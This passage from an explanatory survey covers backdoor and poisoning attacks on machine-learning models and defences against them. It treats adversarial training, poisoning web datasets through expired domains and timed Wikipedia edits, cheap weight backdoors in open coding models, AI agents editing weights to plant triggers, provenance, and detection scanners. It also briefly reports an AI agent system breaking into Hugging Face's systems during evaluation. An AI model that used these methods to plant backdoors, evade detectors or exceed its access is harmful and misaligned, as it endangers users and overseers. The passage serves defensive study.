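Weng and colleagues explain that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore faint patterns and rely on clearly visible ones, such as a patch that always appears with the same class. The paper's NeurIPS meta-reviewer (2020) thought it better to say that robust networks use different features, which makes them quicker to pick up triggers that agree with the label, than to describe the finding as a general trade-off. One result fits neither explanation well. A trigger that only removed the blue from a small area, which people would hardly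 notice, also became more effective, rising from 33.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, showed that the outcome depends on which alterations the network trains against. They reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10 with the usual kind, slight changes to every pixel, for limits up to 12 steps out of 255. At 16 steps the patch stopped working, but clean accuracy fell to about 70%. Training against alterations that move pixels to new positions reduced the patch's success from 100% to 3.03%, with a clean accuracy of 84.21%. The same training did little against a trigger that blends a faint picture over the whole image. Training against slight changes to every pixel, limited to 4 steps, reduced that trigger's success from 98.47% to 4.56%.

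A likely reason is that a network can't learn a backdoor when the trigger is one of the alterations it is trained to resist. A bright patch is not one of those alterations, because it changes a few pixels by far more than 8 or 12 steps. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) describes a newer test consistent with this explanation, in which adversarial training reduced backdoor success from 100% to between 0% and 5%. The networks' error on their own training data rose from 2% to 33% as the poisoned share increased, so they were apparently not learning the poisoned examples.

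Since a defender doesn't know what the trigger looks like, Gao and colleagues combined both kinds of alteration. Across seven triggers on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.24% to 2.44%, but accuracy on clean inputs also fell, from 94.41% to 81.60%.

Adversarial training also affects other backdoor defences. Weng and colleagues tested two filters that look for training examples with unusual features. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, switching from ordinary to adversarial training reduced the share of removed examples that were poisoned from 81.6% to 50.1% for one filter and from 100% to 48.2% for the other. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs the trigger, became more effective. After its repairs, a complicated trigger still worked 39.3% of the time in an ordinarily trained network but only 1.2% of the time in an adversarially trained one. However, the ordinary networks were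 trained on mislabelled poison and the adversarially trained ones on correctly labelled poison, so the type of training may not account for the whole difference.

### Training a model to resist poison

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) adapts adversarial training to data poisoning. At each step, the defender splits a small batch of training pictures in two, treats one part as targets, and alters the other into poisons that would make the model misclassify the targets. The defender then trains the model on both parts with their correct labels. The defender doesn't know the real attacker's target, so each step uses a new random set of targets.

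They tested this in transfer learning against bullseye polytope, with the victim training only the last layer. The attacker poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data and could change each pixel by up to 16 steps. These are the results, in per cent:

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 91.97 |
| Ordinary adversarial training (8 steps) | 5 | 77.80 |
| Training against poisons | 10 | 88.64 |
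| Filter: activation clustering | 0 | 91.34 |
| Filter: spectral signatures | 0 | 92.09 |

The new method reduces accuracy much less than ordinary adversarial training does, but the two filters do even better. The test suited the filters because hundreds of poisons gathered around a single target are easy to spot, and Geiping and colleagues gave the filters the exact number of poisons. The same filters lost accuracy in Weng and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, so a builder who uses both kinds of defence can't assume that their benefits will add up.

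Much of the protection carries over with the pre-trained model. When the public model had this training but the builder retrained the last layer normally on poisoned data, the attack succeeded 20% of the time. In the defended model's features, the poisons no longer clustered around the target. When poisons did come close, the model gave them the target's true class despite their labels, in effect treating them as mislabelled pictures.

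The method is less effective against visible triggers. In an undefended network trained from scratch, a small checkerboard patch worked 69.89% of the time and a small logo worked 79.68% of the time. Training on patches of random noise reduced these rates to 29.77% and 66.06%, so it helped mainly against the checkerboard, which looked like noise. Training on patches cut from other training pictures reduced both rates to about 26%.

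## The access each attacker needs and what it costs

A stranger at the company's staff entrance can't alter the staff photographs or the public face model, so an adversarial example is the only one of the three attacks he can attempt alone. The contractor who sorts the photographs and the publisher of the face model can attempt other attacks. The table compares what each attack requires.

| | Poisoning without a trigger | Backdoor through training data | Backdoor in released weights | Adversarial example |
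|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | Training examples | Training examples | The weights | One input |
| When | Before training ends | Before training ends | Before the builder downloads the model | When the model is in use |
| What he must know | For images, usually the public model and a picture of the target; for text, the task or topic | Where the training data come from | Roughly what the builder will do with the model | Which public model the builder used and, for most targeted attacks, a picture of the target |
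| Must he also control an input later? | No | Yes, unless the trigger occurs naturally | Yes, unless the trigger occurs naturally | Yes |
| Adapted models one attack can reach | One if he poisons a builder's own data; many if he poisons upstream data | One if he poisons a builder's own data; many if he poisons upstream data | Every adapted model in which the backdoor survives | Any model with the same frozen layers, but he must present the input to each |
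| Cost in published tests | 47 minutes of computing for five altered pictures | 250 documents | Less than $100, and in one case less than $30 | About two minutes of computing per picture |

Most of the costs in the last row cover only preparation, not the work of getting documents into a dataset or an altered portrait past a camera.

An attacker who uses adversarial examples needs only a copy of the public model, which he can sometimes identify by querying the system, and a chance to present one input. He can attack a system that has been running for years, and can try another altered picture if the first fails. An attacker who poisons data without a trigger needs access only to the training data, but if the poison fails, he may have to wait a long time for the company to retrain its model.

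A backdoor attacker usually needs access twice, once to plant the backdoor and once to present the trigger. However, the attacker can decide when the attack happens and who benefits from it.

The attacker no longer needs the second kind of access if the trigger appears in the victim's ordinary work, as with the file paths and dates that activated backdoors in earlier experiments. Coding assistants encounter many such triggers. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, describes backdoors that activate when a model works on one codebase. *Poison with Style* (2026) uses a developer's coding style as the trigger. With triggers like these, the attacker gives up control over when the backdoor activates.

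An attacker can also lose that control by accident. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, poisoned an adapter for a small model that detects malicious instructions in text. The intended trigger was a reference to one RFC, a numbered document of the kind that sets internet standards, but a reference to any RFC activated the backdoor. Technical writing often cites RFCs, so a user could activate this backdoor without the attacker's involvement.

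### Buying part of a web dataset

Most experiments with poisoned pre-training data start with the poison already in the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider with little money or skill and no inside help could get it there.

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and an outsider can buy any listed domain whose owner has stopped paying for it. The buyer can then change the pictures at those addresses but not the captions, which are in the published list.

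Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets in 2022 and found that $1,000 would buy control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each. At 2023 prices, less than $60 a year was enough for 0.01%. In LAION-400M, a collection of about 408 million captioned pictures, that amounts to

$$408{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 40{,}800 \text{ pictures}$$

Older datasets are generally more exposed because more of their domains have expired. For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.17% (about 4,400) of the 2.6 million face photographs in VGG Face. New datasets are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could already have controlled 0.1% of it for $1,000, because collecting the pictures had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired in that time.

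To test whether such a purchase would be useful, the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model put one chosen picture in a chosen wrong class 60% of the time. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as obscene more than 90% of the time. These attacks used far fewer pictures than $60 would buy, but the pictures had to have captions that suited the attacker's purpose, so the researchers allowed $1,000 for the domains.

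The purchase affects only people who download the pictures afterwards, so buying domains from the VGG Face list today would not affect a face model trained on those pictures years ago. To estimate how many people would be affected, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset, served no pictures from them and recorded the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

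Their other attack needs no purchase because anyone can edit Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train models on periodic snapshots of the site. These are taken at predictable times, so an attacker can time an edit to be included in a snapshot before it is undone. More than 75% of the words in the training data for the language model BERT came from Wikipedia.

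The researchers also looked for signs that somebody had already used the expired-domain attack. They searched two datasets for domains whose owner and pictures had both changed. They found one, and its new owner was showing advertisements. This is fairly good evidence that nobody had used the attack on those two datasets up to August 2022, since it would have left traces that the search could detect.

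The publishers of six of the ten datasets have since added the integrity checks that Carlini and colleagues recommended. The publisher lists a cryptographic hash for each picture, and the user rejects any picture whose hash doesn't match. A hash is a short code calculated from the file, and it changes if the file does. The researchers also supplied patches for the most popular download program. But three large datasets released after the first version of their paper, including Falcon RefinedWeb, have no such hashes.

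Publishers may hesitate because strict checks discard a lot of data. About five months after the release of LAION-400M, 175 million of its pictures had changed. None of the changes the researchers examined looked malicious, and websites often resize and re-encode their pictures. A user who required matching hashes would have had to discard at least 43% of the dataset to guard against an attack that nobody had yet seen.

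### Malicious code and malicious weights

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two problems that reports of "malicious models" on public repositories mix together. A model file can contain ordinary malware that runs when somebody loads the file and attacks the computer, without necessarily changing the model's answers. The model's weights can also contain a backdoor.

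The documented incidents mostly involve malware. According to Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, the security company JFrog found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reported hundreds of malicious entries on Hugging Face and ClawHub, a repository of add-ons for AI agents. These entries stole login credentials, opened backdoors into computers (as distinct from backdoors in models) and made agents mine cryptocurrency.

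If JFrog's count is typical, fewer than one model in 2,500 contains malware, so "full of malware" is an exaggeration. But the count doesn't measure how many people downloaded the infected models, and a single popular one could do more harm than hundreds that nobody uses.

Documented cases of behaviour hidden in weights are much harder to find. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain*, published by Semgrep, a company that sells code-security tools, stated in July 2026 that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. This is weaker evidence than the result of the expired-domain search, because nobody has a reliable way to check weights. Banerjee, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, similarly says that poisoned training examples can corrupt a model's outputs without leaving obvious traces in the finished model.

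Another, simpler explanation may be that malware in a model file works on anyone who loads it and can steal credentials immediately. A criminal who hides a behaviour in the weights has to wait until somebody gives the model the right input, and may never learn whether it worked. That disadvantage should shrink as more models act as agents that can run commands.

### What it cost to corrupt a model in 2026

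In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a security specialist who teaches at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for Semgrep (TechNews, *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*, 2026), showed that an attacker needs little money to corrupt a model before publishing it. She spent less than $100 and about an hour on the experiment (Priyadarshini, *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, 2026).

Antipov (2026), in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?*, describes Paxton-Fear's experiments in more detail. She first trained an open model to write code in a different style, and it kept to that style even when she told it to stop. After she then trained it on ten examples of another kind, it regularly produced code with a flaw that could let an outsider run commands on the user's computer, even on new requests and in subjects the examples hadn't covered. She found larger models easier to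 corrupt than small ones.

Ten examples is far fewer than the 50 to 90 it took to make GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German. But Souly and colleagues mixed their poisoned examples with at least 1,000 clean ones, as an outsider who supplies data would have to, whereas an attacker who trains the model himself can use whatever data he likes. Antipov calls the result a backdoor but mentions no trigger, so it may be closer to poisoning without one. He also gives no success rate, so the experiment is better evidence about cost than about reliability.

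Others have reported similar costs. The security company ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 on a backdoor in a model with 7 billion weights, according to slabb in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*. The model behaved normally as a coding agent until a trigger phrase made it steal credentials. Mada put backdoors into five open models with a LoRA adapter for each, which took between 14 minutes and a few hours per model on one graphics processor. Antipov also reports that David Kaplan, who leads AI security research at the company Origin, made a model that secretly emailed data to an attacker when it worked on drug development.

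All these attackers trained the model. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) instead had AI agents edit the weights directly. Their targets were five vision-language models, which take a picture and a written instruction and answer in words. Three check images for harmful content, and the other two read text in images. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2. They also designed the trigger, a faint pattern that changes no pixel by more than 4 steps out of 255.

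On the three content checkers, the trigger made the model rate an image as safe between 93% and 100% of the time. This measure excludes images that the model would have rated safe anyway, so it is closer to a flip rate than to the usual attack success rate. On the two text readers, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen text between 78% and 100% of the time. The edits changed as few as three weights per million and did little harm to ordinary performance. One content checker, ShieldGemma 2, scored 0.67 on a standard benchmark before the edits and 0.67 or 0.68 afterwards, depending on which agent made them.

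Agent fees were less than $30 per model, excluding the graphics processor that ran the target model and the work of building the agents' tools. The agents also weren't entirely reliable, since a safety filter stopped Mythos 5.2 on one of the content checkers.

The saving is small compared with the $50 or $100 of the other experiments. The bigger change may be in the skill required, because the agents worked out for themselves which weights to edit. An attacker could publish the edited model under a name that resembles a well-known one, or an insider could replace a company's working copy with it. In both of the researchers' scenarios, the victim uses the model without retraining it. The $30 figure therefore isn't an estimate for a backdoor that survives a builder's fine-tuning, which often removed ordinary backdoors in earlier tests.

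Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a comparable attack on agents, in which the attacker needs to edit fewer than ten neurons. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that the technique, called Lazarus, needs no retraining. When the trigger appears, the agent executes the attacker's command. Both research teams found that AI agents could spot the edits.

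### Post-training data and checkpoints

An attacker who wants to reach coding agents can also target the stages after pre-training. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), from a Microsoft team, describes attacks through the datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) that builders use in post-training. Either route can lead to remote code execution, where the attacker runs programs on the victim's computer.

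The two routes suit different attackers. An attacker who poisons a dataset doesn't have to pay for training, because the builder does it, but the builder also chooses the training settings. An attacker who poisons a checkpoint can test the backdoor before publishing it, but the builder's further training may remove it.

A backdoored image classifier gives a wrong answer, whereas a backdoored coding agent with permission to run commands can do the same damage as malware in a model file, even though its weights contain no code for a scanner to find.

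### Which attacks have happened outside research

Criminals have put malware into model files many times and have also hijacked AI software. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reported that two releases of Microsoft's package for building agents stole credentials for cloud and development services as soon as Python started. These attacks target the software around a model and leave its weights unchanged.

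The evidence for the three attacks on models themselves comes almost entirely from researchers:

| Attack | Research demonstrations | Known use outside research |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web-scale training data | Simulated purchases of expired domains; models trained on poisoned text | None found by Carlini and colleagues |
| Behaviour hidden in released weights | Many, including those for less than $100 | No public evidence for widely used open models, according to Semgrep in July 2026 |
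| Computed adversarial examples against face recognition | Altered digital pictures and printed spectacle frames | Large-scale cheating with masks and deepfakes, which need no such computation |

The gap is widest for hidden behaviour in weights, where the attack takes few resources and publishing a model is easy. Existing evidence can't show whether few criminals have tried it or some have succeeded without anyone noticing.

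### What provenance can establish

Builders can't read a model's behaviour from its weights, so many proposals focus on its provenance, the record of where it came from and who has changed it. Semgrep wants provenance standards and independent auditors. It warns that benchmark scores are a poor substitute because a developer can train a model to do well on them.

The simplest defense is to record the hash of a release and refuse any file that doesn't match. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* argues that this already protects people who stay with the original release from malicious copies, because an attacker who retrains a public model produces a file with a different hash. But a company that runs a closed model on its own servers can replace the weights without telling anyone, and customers have no file to check.

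A matching hash shows that a copy of a model is the same as the original release, but not that the original was clean. A builder choosing a model for the first time also needs a trustworthy source for the hash, and may take it from the attacker's page if the name looks right.

A digital signature adds evidence of who released the file, but it fails if an attacker gains control of the publisher's account or release system. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, attackers hijacked the credentials of an automated release system in June 2026 and released malicious versions of 32 software packages published under a Red Hat name. Because the attackers used that system, the malicious versions came with the signatures meant to confirm their origin. A signature on a model file would have the same weakness.

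Trusting only well-known sources has similar limits, because a publisher's name doesn't prove that a release is safe. The malicious releases of Microsoft's package appeared under the package's real name. Repositories are also targets. In July 2026, an AI agent system that OpenAI was evaluating broke into some of Hugging Face's systems (Willison, 2026). A well-known publisher is still a better choice than an unknown one, because many people use its releases and may notice a problem early.

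A more ambitious check is to repeat the training. Semgrep compares the problem with a demonstration by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. He described a compiler (a program that turns source code into a working program) that secretly added a backdoor to whatever it compiled, which reading the source code would not reveal. flyingpenguin replies that software engineers can expose such a compiler by building the same program independently and comparing the results. The equivalent for a model is to retrain it from a verified copy of its data, which is possible only if the developer has published both the weights and the data.

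Retraining a large model is expensive, and comparing the results is harder than comparing compiler output, because two training runs normally produce different weights even when nobody has tampered with either. If the backdoor came from poisoned web pages, retraining on the same pages would reproduce it. The model would still contain the backdoor even if the publisher were honest, every signature valid and the training record complete.

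The company with the staff entrance also has to consider tampering with its own photographs. If it records a hash of each file on arrival, it can detect later changes by the contractor. To detect him moving a file to another person's folder, it would also have to record the name that goes with each photograph. Neither record would help the company detect an employee who altered his portrait before sending it in.

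None of these checks stops an adversarial example, because the attack works on a genuine model. A matching hash even guarantees that the company's frozen layers are identical to the ones the attacker can download.

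## What each attack leaves to detect and who can find it

A team that can't establish where a model came from can still look for traces of an attack. Where to look depends on the attack:

| Attack | Training data | Weights | Outputs | Incoming inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning without a trigger | Poisoned examples | Changes from training on the poison | The attacker's answer on the target | Nothing unusual |
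| Backdoor through training data | Poisoned examples | A link between trigger and behaviour | The attacker's answer, if the trigger is present | The trigger |
| Backdoor in released weights | Nothing in the team's own data | A link between trigger and behaviour | The attacker's answer, if the trigger is present | The trigger |
| Adversarial example | Nothing | Nothing | A wrong answer to one input | The altered input |

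A team that downloads a model has the weights, can run the model on any input, and can inspect the data it collects for adaptation. Once the model is in use, the team also sees the incoming inputs, but it rarely has the upstream data. If the download is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the team can often get the base model too, which several detection methods require. A customer of a closed model has only inputs and outputs.

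### Filtering the training data

In the traffic-sign attack, the network classifies both a stop sign with a sticker and a genuine speed-limit sign as "speed limit". It recognises the speed-limit sign by its own appearance, but it classifies the stop sign by the features of a stop sign together with the sticker. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) uses this difference to find poisoned training data.

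The defender trains a network on the untrusted data and collects the features from its last hidden layer for every example in one class. After reducing these features to a few dimensions, the defender uses k-means to divide the examples into two groups. In a poisoned class, one group should be mostly genuine and the other mostly poison. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means produces two groups whether or not anyone has poisoned the data, so the defender still has to judge whether the split indicates poisoning. The overview adds that the groups don't separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10 pictures.

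The spectral signature method gives each example a score instead:

$$s(x) = \big( (g(x) - \mu) \cdot v \big)^2$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the features in the example's class, and $v$ is the direction in which those features vary most. Suppose a class has 95 genuine pictures with the value 0 along $v$ and 5 poisoned ones with the value 10. The average is 0.5, so each genuine picture scores 0.25 and each poisoned one 90.25. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the network. In the experiments of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), this often removed all the poisoned examples, and the error on pictures with the trigger fell to within 1% of a clean network's. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the same steps to models that process program code.

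The method fails if the poison doesn't stand out along $v$. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on an attack that keeps the trigger out of the training pictures. There were 100 poisoned pictures among 800, and the researchers made detection easier by specifying the poisoned class and letting the filter flag 135 pictures. For most pairs of classes, it flagged none of the poisoned pictures, and in the best case it flagged almost half of them.

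Feature collision instead leaves a mismatch between a picture's label and its features. The altered frog is labelled "frog", but its features are close to those of airplanes. The 2021 overview describes a defence that compares each training picture with its nearest neighbours in feature space and treats the picture as suspicious if its label differs from theirs.

All these methods examine the training examples, so a publisher could use them on upstream data, but a team that has only the finished model cannot.

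### Filtering data for a frozen encoder

A builder can still filter the data it collects for adaptation. However, these filters were designed for networks in which every layer learns from the poisoned data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, tested them on a frozen encoder with three new layers on top. The new task was CIFAR-10, and 20% of the pictures in the attacker's chosen class were poisoned. One trigger was a small patch and the other a faint picture blended over the whole image. The results, in per cent, were:

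| Trigger | Filter | Poisoned pictures removed | Clean pictures removed | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | None | – | – | 92.21 |
| Patch | Activation clustering | 71.92 | 5.61 | 76.02 |
| Patch | Spectral signatures | 49.76 | 37.19 | 59.24 |
| Blended picture | None | – | – | 89.12 |
| Blended picture | Activation clustering | 0.00 | 6.86 | 82.48 |
| Blended picture | Spectral signatures | 64.48 | 36.81 | 39.21 |

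When the researchers trained the whole network, its features clearly separated poisoned images from clean ones. A frozen encoder never learns to respond to the trigger, so the features of poisoned and clean images overlap. The same filters completely stopped the bullseye polytope attack in an earlier test by Geiping and colleagues, but the conditions of that test favored the filters.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that a builder should look for examples it can trust instead of trying to find all the poison. Their framework, T-Core, first trains new last layers on all the untrusted data. Within each class, it groups the pictures by their features at several layers and keeps those in the largest group at every layer. It then selects the 1% of the class whose nearest neighbours change least from layer to layer. In 212 of 225 combinations of dataset, attack and amount of poison, the selected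 pictures included no poison. Most of the exceptions came from photographs of house numbers, which often show stray digits.

T-Core uses these trusted pictures to find more clean ones. It trains the model's last layers on the rest of the data with the given labels while also training them on the trusted pictures with random wrong labels. The model loses its accuracy on the ordinary task but keeps the link between the trigger and its label. The pictures it now gets most wrong are therefore clean, and T-Core adds them to the trusted set until the set holds 10% of the data.

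The encoder may contain a backdoor too, so T-Core also looks for trustworthy neurons. It first lowers the model's accuracy by adjusting less than 1% of the encoder's weights, then uses the trusted pictures to find which channels (groups of neurons that each respond to one pattern) do most to restore it. It keeps about 90% of the channels, resets the others and retrains them along with the last layers. As the model improves, T-Core adds more data to the trusted set.

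Zhang and colleagues tested the framework on five attacks on encoders and seven on datasets, and report that none of 14 earlier defences matched it. It assumes that most pictures in every class are clean, and it suits large datasets better than small ones. The company with the staff entrance has only 50 photographs of each employee, and 1% of 50 is half a photograph, so it would have to trust a larger share of its pictures from the start. That larger share would be more likely to include poison.

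### Searching a model for its trigger

A team without the training data has to examine the model. Microsoft offers malware scans for prominent models in its Foundry service, but the scans can't detect a backdoor in the weights.

Neural Cleanse (2019), an early method for image classifiers, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class $c$, the defender looks for a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

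$$\min_{m,\,t} \; \sum_x L\big(f((1-m)\,x + m\,t),\; c\big) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

The first term favors patterns that move every picture into class $c$, and the second favors small masks. If nine classes need a patch of about 100 pixels and the tenth needs only 9, the tenth is probably the target of a backdoor. However, the method failed against the latent backdoor.

A defender who runs one search per class needs only ten searches for a ten-class model, but a language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens at every step. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues therefore consider such methods impractical for modern language models (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). Khilar reports that methods of this kind recovered only about 16% of the triggers in a public contest, roughly the same as a simple baseline that sampled sentences at random (*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*,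 2026).

Bullwinkel and colleagues made the search much smaller by using two weaknesses of poisoned language models. Such models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, and they process a trigger differently from other text. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, and many of the resulting texts resemble examples from the model's fine-tuning.
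2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in these texts.
3. It cuts the strings into short candidates, puts each one in front of a few ordinary questions and keeps the ten that look most like triggers.
4. It tests whether any of the ten changes the model's answers to other questions in a consistent way.

To rank the candidates in the third step, the scanner computes

$$L(x) = \gamma A(x) + \delta H(x) + \zeta D(x)$$

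and prefers low values. $A$ measures how strongly the model draws on the candidate while it processes the question. This is often low for a real trigger, because a model that always gives the same reply after the trigger has no need to combine it with the question. $H$ is the entropy of the output, which is low when the model is almost certain of each next token. $D$ is the average log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate, which falls when a trigger makes that answer unlikely.

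The researchers tested the scanner on 41 backdoored models that repeat a fixed sentence when the trigger appears. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner found 36 (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six models that write insecure code when triggered. The scanner needs only the model files, so any team that downloads a model could run it. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

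Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, the chance of no false alarms would still be $0.8^{13}$, or about 5.5%. The last step also needs a measure suited to the kind of behaviour. The researchers used one for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, and a defender who suspects something else would have to design a new one.

Later tests suggest that the scanner works less well outside the original experiments. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun and colleagues ran it on four models with explicit triggers, and it detected two of them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to the meaning of a message instead of a fixed string. Only one of 512 texts sampled from that model was related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The researchers sampled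 these texts without the scanner's opening marker or its 510 settings, so they tested its main assumption but not the complete scanner.

Some triggers may not appear in a conversation. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives as examples a particular tool, a set of permissions, and events spread over several turns. It concludes that testing a model in a chat window can't establish how it will behave inside a different agent system.

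### Finding poison that has no trigger

A model with a poisoned task, like those in the PoisonForge experiments, has no trigger to reconstruct. Sun and colleagues ran the Haystack scanner on 18 such models, and it flagged none. Their median score was 0.14, slightly below the 0.17 of eight clean models. The poisoned models had memorised the attacker's content, and fragments of it appeared in the text extracted from all 18. But putting those fragments in front of a question didn't change the answer, because only a request for the target task activates the poisoned behaviour.

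Sun and colleagues therefore compare the suspect model with the base model it came from. Their method needs only the outputs of both. In the first stage, the defender goes through 141 tasks, such as writing verse or summarising a dialogue, with up to 30 prompts for each. The base model writes the beginning of an answer, and both models then predict every token of it. If $p$ and $q$ are their probabilities for the next token, the difference between them is

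$$D = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p) + H(q)}{2}$$

where $H$ is again the entropy. $D$ is zero if the models agree. If one model gives two tokens 90% and 10% and the other gives them 10% and 90%, the average is 50% each, and $D$ is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The defender averages $D$ over each task and keeps the three tasks with the largest differences.

Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions, so in the second stage the defender checks what the model writes. The defender collects 90 answers from each model on each of the three tasks and classifies the suspect model as poisoned if a word or phrase occurs in at least 60% of its answers and in none of the base model's.

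The researchers tested 216 poisoned models, half based on Llama and half on Qwen. The method identified the correct task for 56 of the 108 Llama models and 61 of the 108 Qwen models, or 54% overall. It flagged one of 30 clean models. On 48 further clean models, each fine-tuned on a different task, it flagged one or two, depending on the random seed.

The 54% figure understates the method's performance because many of these attacks hardly worked. Among the 53 Llama models that gave the attacker's content in at least 60% of their answers, the method identified the correct task for 45. Missing an attack matters less when it rarely succeeds, but a model that recommends the wrong medicine in 40% of its answers would still be dangerous.

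Detection requires access to the base model. With the target task supplied but no base model for comparison, the second stage flagged 107 of the 108 Llama models but also 28 of the 30 clean ones. Access to the weights didn't help. Comparing the two models' outputs put the target task in the top three for 73 of the Llama models, while two comparisons of their internal states did so for only 25 and 29.

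The defender also needs a list of tasks that includes the attacker's target. When the researchers removed the target task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. If an attacker had poisoned the base model itself, both models might share the unwanted behaviour, and comparing them would then show no difference.

### Reading the weights without running the model

In November 2026, two studies tried to find backdoors from the weights alone. Both subtracted the base model's weights from the suspect model's and examined the difference.

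Khilar measures how strongly this difference acts on each token in the early layers of the network. A high value on its own means little, because fine-tuning tends to strengthen the same directions whatever the data. Two unrelated clean models had very similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore also needs several clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model (five are enough) and computes

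$$z = \frac{s - \bar{s}}{\sigma}$$

where $s$ is a token's value in the suspect model, and $\bar{s}$ and $\sigma$ are its average and standard deviation in the clean ones. Suppose one token has a value of 5.0, compared with a clean average of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its score is only 0.4. A token with a value of 2.0, an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 10 and is much more suspicious.

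In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the highest-scoring token belonged to the trigger phrase. Khilar had fixed the method in writing before creating these triggers, which makes the result more convincing. But the models were small, with a few hundred million weights each, and had learned a simple artificial task. The method also doesn't locate the backdoor itself. After Khilar reset all the examined weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

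Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, used a language model as the reviewer. A script summarises the weight difference on one page, listing the tokens that fine-tuning affected most. The reviewer reads this page with a short description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do, and looks for anything else that could affect security. The backdoor in the main test made a small code-writing model send web requests to the wrong host. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models, described the change correctly in all 40, and flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%). When the description permitted the change of host, the reviewer flagged only one of the 47.

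The experiment doesn't show that reading weights is the best approach. A short script that applied a fixed rule to the same page did almost as well, and Bulut found no significant difference between the two. The reviewer also did at least as well with a summary of the models' outputs, which Bulut made by running the base model and the suspect on six example tasks and listing the tokens that had become more likely. With that summary, the reviewer found 46 of the 47 backdoored models. Of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, it found 41 from the outputs and none from the weights.

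Even a false-alarm rate of 2.2% is a problem for anyone who screens a large repository. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor of a kind that Bulut's reviewer can find. Among 100,000 models, the reviewer would flag about 85 of the 100 backdoored ones and about 2,200 clean ones, so fewer than 4% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a scanner that can rate a model as "backdoored" or merely "suspicious". It rated four of the five backdoored models as backdoored, and the fifth and all 17 clean models as suspicious. The "backdoored" rating was informative because no clean model received it, but a team that also rejected suspicious models would have rejected every clean one.

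An attacker who anticipates one of these scans can often defeat it.

### Inspecting incoming inputs

Many researchers have tried to detect adversarial examples using statistical properties that seem to distinguish altered images from natural ones. Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten such detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and bypassed all of them.

The detectors had mostly faced attackers who tried to fool only the classifier. Carlini and Wagner considered attackers who also know about the detector and include it in their calculations. In outline, such an attacker looks for

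$$\min_{x'} \; \|x' - x\|^2 + \lambda_1 L\big(f(x'), c\big) + \lambda_2 D(x')$$

where $D$ is the detector's measure of how suspicious the input looks. If the detector is a neural network, the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects $D$, just as he does for the classifier. The properties that the detectors relied on came from particular attacks, and a different attack could avoid them.

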